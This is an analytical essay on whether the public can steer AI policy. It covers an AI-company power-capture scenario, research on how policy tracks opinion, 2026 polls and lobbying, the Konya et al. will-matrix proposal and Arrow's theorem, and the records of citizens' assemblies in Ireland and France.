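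So far, few Americans rely on AI for political information. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the November 2026 elections, and only 10% to decide whom to vote for.

Events in the Apex story also move faster than elections. Americans choose a president in 2028, a year before the breakthrough. They can elect a new Congress in 2030, but candidates would find it hard to campaign on the work of a secret council. By the next presidential election, in 2032, the government already relies on AI companies for most of its revenue. A president who took office in 2033 could try to abolish the council, but that would risk disrupting an economy that depended on it.

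The least convincing part of the story is how little resistance Apex meets. The merger would reduce the influence of other large companies, foreign governments and many members of Congress, and they could pay for their own analysis. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that voters, civil society and the media will try hard to keep their power if they can tell what is going on. Apex therefore depends heavily on secrecy and on there being no AI good enough to check its claims.

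### How closely policy followed opinion before AI

The Apex story would depart less from normal politics if governments had never paid much attention to the public. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page came close to concluding this about the United States. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

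Gilens and Page found that the preferences of affluent people and interest groups helped to predict policy, but those of average citizens had almost no effect once the other two were taken into account. A proposed change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did.

Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because affluent people usually wanted the same thing. Bashir (2015) stresses in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the dispute is therefore about why average citizens got their way, and whether the United States has only "democracy by coincidence". He argued, partly from a simulation, that the method underestimated average citizens' influence. Gilens disputed the simulation in a published reply.

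*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used a simpler method on the same data, counting how often each group got its way. Majorities of the middle and affluent groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, not distinguishable from an even split. They did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. The government made 37% of the changes only the affluent majority favoured, compared with 26% of those only the middle majority favoured. Poor people did worse than either group, mostly because the middle and the affluent blocked policies the poor wanted.

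The newest analysis, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026), found a statistical error in Gilens's earlier work, which had reached similar conclusions. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens had kept only the proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns divided these into those the affluent supported more and those the poor supported more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to pass. But the proposals the affluent supported more passed more often overall, and these tended to have less support among the poor. Combining the two sets therefore hid the link between poor people's support and policy, an example of Simpson's paradox.

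Enns then created 1,000 artificial datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence. Applied to these datasets, Gilens's method showed almost no influence for the poor and three times the true influence for the affluent, nearly the same as his published results. Correcting the error in the real data produced about equal estimates of influence for the two groups. But when Enns created data in which only the affluent mattered, the corrected method still showed some influence for the poor. The groups' opinions are too similar to tell from these data which group politicians follow. Enns could compare the public as a whole with interest groups, and found that policy followed public opinion at least as closely as it followed business groups' positions.

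The "affluent" in these data are people like a family with two teachers in Bakersfield, California, who might have earned about $155,000 in 2022, so the data don't measure the influence of billionaires. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026). Gelman found it hard to imagine that political influence does not rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top, and Enns agreed. The lack of data on the very rich is a serious gap for AI, because the people who own and run the leading companies are much richer than the affluent group studied here.

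More recent data suggest that the party in power matters a great deal. In the interview *Which groups win policy under each party?* (Grossmann, 2026), the political scientist Agustin Markarian described a study of policies from 2006 to 2022. White Americans got what they wanted much more often than other groups when Republicans held the presidency or the Senate, but the gaps across the whole period were small. In unpublished work, Markarian and his colleagues found no large overall advantage for people earning more than $150,000, although this group also did better under Republicans. The surveys covered only five to ten policies a year, and their organisers chose most of these from Congress's agenda, so the results mostly leave out popular ideas that never reached Congress.

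*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* also reports a small but important advantage for the rich in other countries. The gap was not systematically larger where unions were weak or turnout was low. This is some evidence against the view that people's influence depends mainly on their ability to withhold their work, though union membership is only a rough measure of that ability.

Public opinion probably did affect American policy before AI, but popular proposals often failed. Respondents usually favoured the policies in Markarian's data, yet only about half became law. A gap between public opinion and policy on AI therefore does not by itself show that AI companies have captured the government. But if "democracy by coincidence" is even partly right, AI could make matters worse by separating its owners' interests from everyone else's.

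### American opinion and policy on AI in 2026

In the poll that Labow reported, 64% of American adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought too slowly. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Earlier surveys had similar results on the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who said too fast at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May with a similar question.

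President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The article reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly, so people who wanted slower progress had no obvious way to vote for it.

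On 29 September, the day after the poll ended, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, whose voluntary commitments include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

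A voluntary deal can put some checks in place long before Congress could pass a law. But members of Congress did not have to vote on this one, so voters cannot hold them responsible for its contents. Companies can also abandon a promise more easily than they can get a law repealed. The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Making them binding would address enforcement, but audits alone would not slow AI development.

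AI companies also spend money to influence the laws that Congress and the states do consider. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation.

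These sums do not show how many votes the spending changed. But even a legislator who never faces a hostile advertisement may avoid sponsoring an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores. Rival donors make it harder for one company to dominate, but like the competing railways of the 1870s, neither side is accountable to the public.

### Votes on data centres

Local voters have had a more direct say over the data centres that AI needs. In binding local ballots in November 2026, they nearly always voted to restrict construction.

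These results are strong evidence that formal channels still work when the law gives voters a binding choice. National lobbying and a friendly president did not protect the companies from these votes. The results are weaker evidence of what the whole country wants, because campaigners tend to get measures onto the ballot where opposition is already strong. Local voters can decide only what happens on local land, so a company that loses in one town can build in another. None of the measures let voters decide how fast AI should develop or who should control it.

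Opinion polls cover those larger questions, but many of the answers are shallow. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed one. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Many of the original supporters had apparently not considered the cost, or had assumed there would be none. People who say AI is developing too fast might also change their minds if slowing down meant waiting longer for a new medicine.

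Some answers are more stable than others. In Pew's survey, 16% of people said they were not sure about the pace of AI, while almost everyone in the poll Labow reported gave a definite answer. Yet the share who said "too fast" was nearly the same in both. This suggests that the people who say "too fast" mostly do not include the less certain ones, and that the concern is fairly stable, though nobody knows what people would give up to act on it.

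Elected representatives may also have good reasons to depart from public opinion. For example, they can hear secret evidence about China's progress and have more time to study it. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of Parliament owed them his own judgment, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinions. But he made this argument to them openly, and they could replace him. He withdrew from the 1780 election there when it became clear he would lose. The voters in the Apex story cannot replace the three Oversight Council members who represent the company.

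## The proposal to steer institutions by the considered will of the public

Elections let people replace their own government, but not a foreign president or a company's executives. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (December 2023), Konya and colleagues propose that every powerful institution should keep finding out the considered will of the people it affects, and act on it. They want governments, companies and AI systems to align with "the will of humanity", meaning the considered wants of every living person.

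Konya and colleagues start from the belief that humanity should choose its own future. Powerful institutions control most of the world's resources, so if they all pursued one aim, choosing that aim would amount to choosing the future. People would keep that choice only if the aim was whatever they themselves wanted. Konya and colleagues accept that this won't persuade anyone who thinks humanity should hand control to a superior AI. They also say that a local government should follow the will of only the people it affects, and that only bodies such as the United Nations or a superintelligence should follow the will of all humanity.

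This argument supports people's freedom to choose, but it doesn't show that they will choose well. Even after careful thought, a majority may want to mistreat a minority. Konya and colleagues count both a craving for tiramisu and a moral objection to eating animals as part of a person's will, because they think it ethically dubious to exclude anything from the start.

### Governments, companies and AI as one kind of system

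According to the paper, a parliament, a company and a chatbot all work in the same basic way. Each finds out what a group of people want, lists possible actions, predicts their effects, judges which effects best fit those wants, and acts. A parliament learns this from elections and polls, and a company from sales and market research. A chatbot's developers ask people to rate its answers, then train it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones.

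The comparison lets people apply lessons from one kind of institution to another, but the differences matter too. A parliament passes a few laws at a time, so it mainly needs to know where people agree. An AI system might take millions of actions a minute, and Konya and colleagues point out that it would also need information about where people disagree, to identify actions that many of them would reject. Companies differ in another way, because they learn mostly about people who can pay.

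Many institutions carry out the same steps to pursue another goal, such as profit. Konya and colleagues describe "hijacking" such an institution by replacing its goal with the will of the people it affects, and admit that this would probably require support from powerful people inside it. Those people would lose some of their power, so it is far from certain that they would agree.

### Three mandates for action

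The first of the paper's three "mandates" is to create a public record, trusted by nearly everyone, of what humanity wants. An international organisation would continuously question a representative sample of people in every country and publish the results for free. An endowment would pay for this work, so no funder could threaten to withdraw.

The second mandate is to build deliberation into powerful institutions. Supporters would try to convince politicians that deliberation helps them win re-election, and companies that it raises profits.

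The third is to make the most powerful AI systems follow the will of humanity. Governments could tax an AI system's revenue in proportion to its misalignment, so that a completely misaligned system would earn its owner nothing. They could also require a licence, or agree on rules through a global deliberation. Supporters of the proposal could also try to build the most powerful AI themselves before anyone else does.

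Aviv Ovadya, who co-wrote the paper, added a statement of his reservations. He supports its general aims, but worries that talk of winning a race could be counterproductive and that "the will of humanity" might suggest everyone wants the same things. He is right about the race, because a group that won it would have the kind of power the proposal is supposed to prevent, and everyone else would have to trust it to start obeying them.

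The paper suggests spending $10 billion to $100 billion a year on the mandates. This figure deserves little weight because it rests on guesses about how much of the world's energy use already serves what people want, such as 60% in liberal democracies and 10% in the most closed autocracies.

Progress since 2023 has been modest. The closest thing to the global record is a series of online consultations that reached more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries in 2025, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*. Ovadya now runs the AI & Democracy Foundation, which advises governments and AI companies on democratic methods. His co-authors Konya and Flynn Devine are also on its team. But Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, judges that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses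 AI.

Konya is also co-founder and chief scientist of Remesh, according to DemocracyNext's *The Deliberation Technology DelibTech Network* (2026). Remesh sells software for large group discussions, and the paper names it as one of two products that could produce the global record. This is a good reason to want independent tests of the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### The will matrix

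Konya and colleagues record what people want in a table called a will matrix. Each row is a person and each column is a statement about the future, such as "Keep the river full". The entry *w*(*i*,*j*) is how well statement *j* matches what person *i* wants. A second number, *m*(*j*,*k*), is how well statement *j* fits a possible future *k*. Person *i*'s support for that future is the sum of *w*(*i*,*j*) × *m*(*j*,*k*) over all the statements.

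Suppose a town with three residents is deciding how much river water a data centre may use. The first statement is "Local taxes fall" and the second is "The river stays full". In future 1, the company takes all the water it wants and pays the town generously, so this future scores 1 on the first statement and 0 on the second. In future 2, the town limits the water and the company pays less, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.7. Resident A gives the first statement a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.2, so A's support for future 2 is 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.64.

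| | Weight on taxes | Weight on the river | Support for future 1 | Support for future 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Total | | | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| Lowest | | | 0.10 | 0.52 |

If the town adds up everyone's support, future 1 wins by 2.00 to 1.91. If it uses the same levels of support but protects whoever would be worst off, future 2 wins by 0.52 to 0.10.

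### How the aggregation rule distributes power

An aggregation rule turns many people's judgments into one result. C gets nothing under a rule that adds up people's judgments, and also gets nothing under a majority vote, because A and B both prefer future 1. Under the rule that protects the worst-off, C would still win if a thousand more people like A moved to the town. Whoever chooses the rule therefore decides how much power C has, and can choose the outcome if they have already seen the table.

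The result also depends on the forecasts. If an expert rated future 2's fit with the statement about taxes at 0.55 rather than 0.5, its total would rise to 2.01 and it would win under both rules. A company that supplied the forecasts, as Apex did in 80,000 Hours' story, could influence the result without changing anyone's answers.

Konya and colleagues leave the choice of rule open, but some of them had to choose one in later projects. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They divided the participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each statement's main score was its level of agreement in the group that agreed with it least, so a larger group had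 no advantage.

Five demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, had at least 90% support in every group. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had 84% support in the group that favoured it least. The participants had all chosen to work for peace, so their answers are weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general think. The researchers also warn that their method tends to favour bland statements, because people agree on those more easily than on concrete plans.

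Giving every group a veto makes sense in peace talks, because any side can walk away. But the rule also gives power to whoever defines the groups. In a dispute about taxes, it might let a few very rich people block an increase that everyone else wanted, if the organisers had counted them as a separate group.

In a related experiment, *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked about 600 members of the American public how language models should respond to questions about mental health, and also worked with seven experts. They kept an objective only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group they measured, such as age groups and political parties. The final sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support, compared with 76% for a policy on the same subject from an earlier project.

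The researchers suspect that support rose because they asked the public only about aims, which are easier to agree on, and left the experts to write the detailed rules. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to help a suicidal person stay alive, but people may disagree about whether it should call the police. Under this method the experts settle that question, so some of the public's influence passes to them.

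### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. The second is that the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. The third is that no one person always gets their way regardless of what the others want.

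Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the three residents have money for only one of a tax cut, a river clean-up or a new school. A ranks them in that order. B prefers the river, then the school, then the tax cut, while C prefers the school, then the tax cut, then the river. The tax cut beats the river by two votes to one, the river beats the school, and the school beats the tax cut. If the council holds one vote between two options and a second between the winner and the third, the option left until last always wins. The person who sets the order of the votes can therefore choose which option wins.

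A will matrix might avoid this problem because it records how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. Ranking options by their total strength never produces a cycle. But the totals make sense only if a 1 from A means as much as a 1 from C, and Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that measuring strength does not avoid Arrow's result without such comparisons between people. In the water example, future 2 would have the highest total if C's answers counted for 15% more. People who know their answers will be added up also have a reason to exaggerate.

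Konya and colleagues mention Arrow's theorem only in a note, where they blame the difficulty on fixed preferences and reply that deliberation allows preferences to change. This only partly answers the theorem, which also applies to whatever rankings people have when they finish deliberating. But deliberation may make circular majority votes less likely. They cannot occur if everyone sees the options as lying along one line, for example from low to high spending, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. Christian List and colleagues found in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) that people's rankings moved closer to this pattern after they deliberated, particularly on less prominent issues.

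### Who chooses the questions

Nobody could fill in a will matrix for the whole of humanity. Konya and colleagues imagine that each of the roughly eight billion people on Earth contributes one statement, and that judging a statement takes ten seconds. If everyone judged statements nonstop for a year, without sleeping, each person would get through about 3.15 million, and the matrix would be 0.04% full. Finishing it at that rate would take more than 30 lifetimes. If people gave an hour a year instead, they would each judge 360 statements, or 0.0000045% of the total.

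The practical problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because many statements would mean nearly the same thing, and a town needs only a few to decide about its river. Software can also predict some of the missing answers from the ones people give, but someone still has to decide which statements people see.

That choice can matter more than the aggregation rule. Suppose the organisers in the water example ask only about taxes. Support for future 1 is then 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and each person's support for future 2 is half that. Future 1 now wins on both total support and the support of the worst-off person. Everyone appears to prefer it, even C, because nobody was asked about the river.

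Konya and colleagues suggest that a language model could write a large number of questions and select those likely to draw the most varied answers. This would make it harder for an official to leave out the river, but would give some influence to whoever trained the model. The peacebuilding project used a simpler safeguard in which representatives of each side reviewed the questions together before anyone answered them. That works when the sides are known in advance and have people to speak for them, which is harder to arrange for all of humanity.

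### Whether a public will exists before anyone asks

On many subjects the public may not have formed a will, though Konya and colleagues write of "sensing" it as if it were already there. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, about a third gave an opinion, according to *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980).

Even when individuals know what they want, the public as a whole may have no single preference. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from Arrow's theorem and related results that "the will of the people" has no definite meaning, because different fair voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. He valued elections mainly as a way to remove bad rulers. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that Riker's historical examples of voting cycles are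 mistaken, and that reasonable voting rules usually produce the same winner in practice.

Riker's objection is less damaging to the will matrix than it first seems, because the matrix keeps each person's wants separate until someone chooses a rule for combining them. Missing opinions are a more serious problem, because if a person has never thought about a question, a prediction of their answer describes a judgment they have not made.

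The political theorist Bernard Manin instead argued in *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987) that a decision is legitimate because of the process in which people form their will, rather than because it matches a will they already had. Konya and colleagues sometimes come close to this view, as when they say that deliberative technology expands human will by making it easier for people to act on their preferences.

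Whether the public has an opinion before deliberating probably depends on the question. People already want to keep their homes and feed their children, and a good survey can measure that. But few people have a settled view on how much computing power one company should control. Deliberation on questions like this partly creates the opinion it is meant to measure, and the organisers help to shape that opinion when they choose the experts and the reading material.

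Knowing what the public wants is also different from letting the public decide. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell criticises many proposals for AI and democracy for treating democracy as a source of information about public opinion. A representative group may accurately report what the public would think, but the public did not authorise it to decide anything and cannot hold it to account. Farrell's example is a call for proposals in which OpenAI sought the public's views on how chatbots should handle disputed opinions, but not on who should approve new models or who should get the money.

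Konya and colleagues go beyond providing information in one thought experiment, about the government of a new colony on Mars. Citizens would make laws directly, with the help of deliberative software, and could dismiss the officials who handled emergencies. The researchers chose Mars so that they could ignore the main obstacle on Earth, which is that somebody already holds power.

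## How citizens' assemblies work and what governments do with their results

Governments usually decide whether citizens deliberate, on which question, and what to do with their conclusions. They have allowed such deliberation fairly often. Bürgerrat's *Impacts of citizens' assemblies* reports more than 700 "mini-publics" (groups of randomly selected citizens who deliberate on a public question) since British Columbia, Canada, held the first modern citizens' assembly in 2004.

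Most deliberative processes are small. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Česnulaitytė analysed 289 of them up to October 2019 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. About half were local. The most common type, the citizens' jury or panel, had 34 members on average, lasted about four days and cost around €67,000. Only six were full citizens' assemblies, in which members learn, discuss and make recommendations over several meetings, and these cost €1.8 million on average.

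### From the lottery to the final vote

The body that calls an assembly normally writes its question. If a town asks its assembly how to accommodate a data centre, the members cannot easily recommend against having one.

Organisers then choose the members by lottery, a method known as sortition. Most people decline the invitation, and those who accept tend to be better educated and more interested in politics, so organisers usually hold a second lottery among them, with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. For the European Union's 2026 panel on democracy, recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places, and interested residents entered the final draw, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*.

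Quotas correct only for the traits organisers measure. Suppose a town invites 10,000 residents and 500 accept, and 60% of those 500 have degrees, compared with 30% of the town. The second lottery can reduce the share of graduates to 30%, but all the members will still be people who wanted to spend their weekends discussing policy. *Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy*, a study of a Polish assembly, found that dissatisfied and radical members benefited as much as everyone else, but warned that assemblies tend to recruit people who are already engaged in politics. Whoever chooses the quotas can also bias the group. For example, an assembly on farming could have no farmers if its quotas cover only age and sex.

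The members next read briefings and question experts and campaigners. Organisers could leave out a strong critic, or present a fringe view as one of two equal sides. A common safeguard is to have people who disagree with one another check the material. In France, about 30 social scientists watched the climate convention of 2019–20, in which 150 citizens proposed ways to cut emissions. In *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) report that the committee running the convention significantly influenced how members saw the issues. The members still took a carbon tax off the agenda, so the committee did not control them.

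Most of the discussion happens in small groups, where a facilitator keeps order and encourages quiet people to speak. A facilitator can favour one side by choosing who speaks next or summarising one argument better than another. Confident members can also tilt the discussion. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports researchers' warning that the usual style of discussion often silences minorities even when the lottery has included them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people voiced in discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion later moved, especially when they justified it well. The novelty of an argument did not predict these shifts in the same way. This is encouraging if good justifications are usually right, but it also gives an advantage to people practised at arguing.

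Finally, the members draft recommendations and vote on them. They usually need help from lawyers or officials, who may change the meaning of a proposal while making it workable. The French members chose the ideas themselves, and legal and technical advisers helped turn them into detailed measures. *Deliberating on Climate Action* notes that the convention emphasized consensus so much that it left little room for dissent. The members approved 149 measures and rejected only one, a 28-hour working week. Agreement this broad may mean that members persuaded each other, or that they were reluctant to vote down a colleague's proposal after nine months of work.

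A vote doesn't necessarily make the discussion worse, but the discussion needs time. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 mini-publics and found that participants reasoned better when organisers combined early group-building with a longer process.

### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll, a kind of mini-public that omits the drafting. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read a balanced briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again in private. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without deliberating, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

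Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that having participants answer privately reduces the pressure to go along with the group. They also defend the discussions, which are the expensive part. In earlier experiments that separated discussion from information, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

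The disadvantage is that participants can only rate proposals somebody else wrote, so residents judging a data centre could not add a condition the organisers had not thought of.

### Fishkin's trilemma

In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin argued that democratic reformers want political equality, mass participation and real deliberation, but that efforts to achieve any two tend to undermine the third.

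A referendum gives every voter an equal say and lets millions take part, but few of them study the question because one vote is very unlikely to change the result. A meeting open to anyone can attract a crowd and hold a serious discussion, but the people who come will be unusually interested, angry or free to attend. Sortition, or choosing members by lottery, gives everyone a roughly equal chance of a place and lets the members deliberate properly, but it leaves out nearly everybody. A panel of 150 includes about one in every three million people in the European Union.

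The philosopher Cristina Lafont has asked why people who were not in a citizens' assembly should accept its result. Her objection is strongest when deliberation works well and members change their minds, because many of the people they are supposed to represent will then disagree with them. If members leave with the opinions they arrived with, an ordinary poll would have given the same answer.

Fishkin's main answer is that the result shows what the public would think under good conditions, though this doesn't amount to their consent. Another answer is to let everyone deliberate. In *Deliberation Day* (2004), Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups before an election. No country has tried this, but it is possible in principle. The trilemma is therefore a practical difficulty rather than a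 proven impossibility like Arrow's theorem, and enough money or better software might overcome it.

### Whether deliberation changes minds, and for how long

The best evidence comes from America in One Room, a series of deliberative polls. For the first, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaires but did not take part in the discussions.

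Fishkin and his colleagues examined the 26 proposals on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most sharply. Over the weekend, the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Republican support for protecting people who had come to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. The control group hardly changed. There were reasons to expect the weekend to make divisions worse, because partisans often look for flaws in arguments they dislike and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme as they talk.

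The parties did not converge on everything. For example, Fishkin and colleagues recorded a gap of 4.6 points on a Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, before the weekend and 5.0 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Biased briefings could also explain the changes, though a crude push in one direction is unlikely. Opinion moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, although they might not have noticed subtle influence.

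Most of the change did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. The participants had moved much of the way back to their original views, and the remaining difference disappeared when they were compared with the control group. The researchers respond that a government consulting the public needs people's judgment while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable, but a government that delays for a year may find that the members no longer support what they recommended.

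In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants who had deliberated, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing.

This result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. A 24-point difference in the lead is equivalent to about 12 in every 100 voters switching from Trump to Biden because of one weekend a year earlier. The researchers found that the weekend's changes in policy views raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people with middling views, so most of the gap remains unexplained. The two groups were similar in age, education and party, but people who will fly to Dallas to talk about politics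 may differ in unmeasured ways from people who only fill in a questionnaire.

A larger poll in 2021 was held online, with software moderating the groups. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues) describes how 962 people discussed climate and energy, while 661 served as controls. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On many of them, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power stations. A year later, the importance people gave to climate change helped predict which party they wanted to control Congress, but only if they had deliberated. There was no such effect for crime, which they had not discussed.

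The clearest evidence that participants' opinions last comes from *America in One Room*, a June 2023 poll on voting and elections. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab followed up with more than 500 participants about three months later.

| Overall share of participants who | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| supported restoring voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
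| opposed letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| supported checking a random sample of ballots after each election | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| supported ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |

For three of these four proposals, roughly half of the change in opinion lasted. Fishkin's laboratory selected the four because the change had lasted, so the average for the whole poll may be lower. The laboratory also helped run and evaluate all of these polls, and studies by teams with no stake in the method would be more convincing. Still, the large control groups and repeated results are strong evidence that deliberation changes opinions at the time. How much of the change lasts seems to vary with the subject and with how much later participants are surveyed again.

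### Ireland

Ireland has done more than any other country to connect assemblies to binding decisions. Parliament sets up each assembly, the government specifies the topic, and the Taoiseach (prime minister) nominates the chair. The first, the Convention on the Constitution of 2012–14, had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. Later ones had 99 citizens. The government promised to respond to each convention report within four months and to give a date for a referendum on any constitutional change it accepted.

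The convention recommended same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in 2015. On the same day, 73% rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. A later assembly recommended replacing the constitutional ban on most abortions, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. Giraudet and colleagues consider these three referendums an important exception to a general pattern of politicians picking the proposals they like.

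The record since then is more mixed. In October 2018, voters removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution, as the convention had suggested. In March 2024, they heavily rejected two changes on the family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the defeat doesn't only reflect what voters thought of the assembly's proposals. Altogether, voters approved three of the six changes.

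Because Ireland can amend its constitution only by referendum, people not selected by the lottery had the final say, which partly answers Lafont's objection. The assemblies' effect on the results is less clear, since polls already showed a majority for same-sex marriage before the convention met. They may have mattered more by showing nervous politicians that ordinary people could discuss abortion calmly and support a change.

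Most topics do not need a referendum, so the outcome depends on ministers. *Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026) describes the assembly on biodiversity loss, which met between May 2022 and January 2023. Under its terms, the recommendations went to a cross-party committee, which endorsed them all. In 2024 the government supported all but ten of the more than 150 recommendations. But supporting a recommendation is much easier for a government than funding it or imposing it on farmers.

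### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron announced the climate convention in April 2019, after a rise in fuel tax had set off months of protest by the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests). The prime minister asked it to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". It met for nine months and cost €6.7 million. According to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), Macron promised that the most developed proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation.

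This was an unusually strong promise, and Macron could not keep all of it on his own because Parliament was free to amend whatever he sent. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep. Macron rejected three of the 149 proposals in June 2020 and promised to pass on the other 146. Parliament adopted some of them in a climate law in 2021, often in a weaker form. The convention also proposed adding climate protection to the constitution, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, so the planned referendum never took place.

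The number of proposals the government adopted depends on who counts them. In late 2020 the campaign group Réseau Action Climat listed 12 measures that the government considered partly or completely implemented, although they were missing from the budget bill that should have contained them. For one of these, a proposal to encourage compostable packaging, the group's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* quotes the government's justification, which was €80 million to help local authorities deal with organic waste.

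The members had proposed a crime of "ecocide", which the government reduced to a lesser offence. When they rated the government's response, they gave its treatment of this proposal 2.7 out of ten, Natura Sciences reported.

*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) gives a later count, in which the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations (about 30) as the citizens wrote them and another 51% (about 76) in modified form. It had not implemented the remaining 43 or so. A critic could fairly cite the 20% figure, while a minister could cite 71% by including the modified proposals, even though the modifications may have removed most of their effect.

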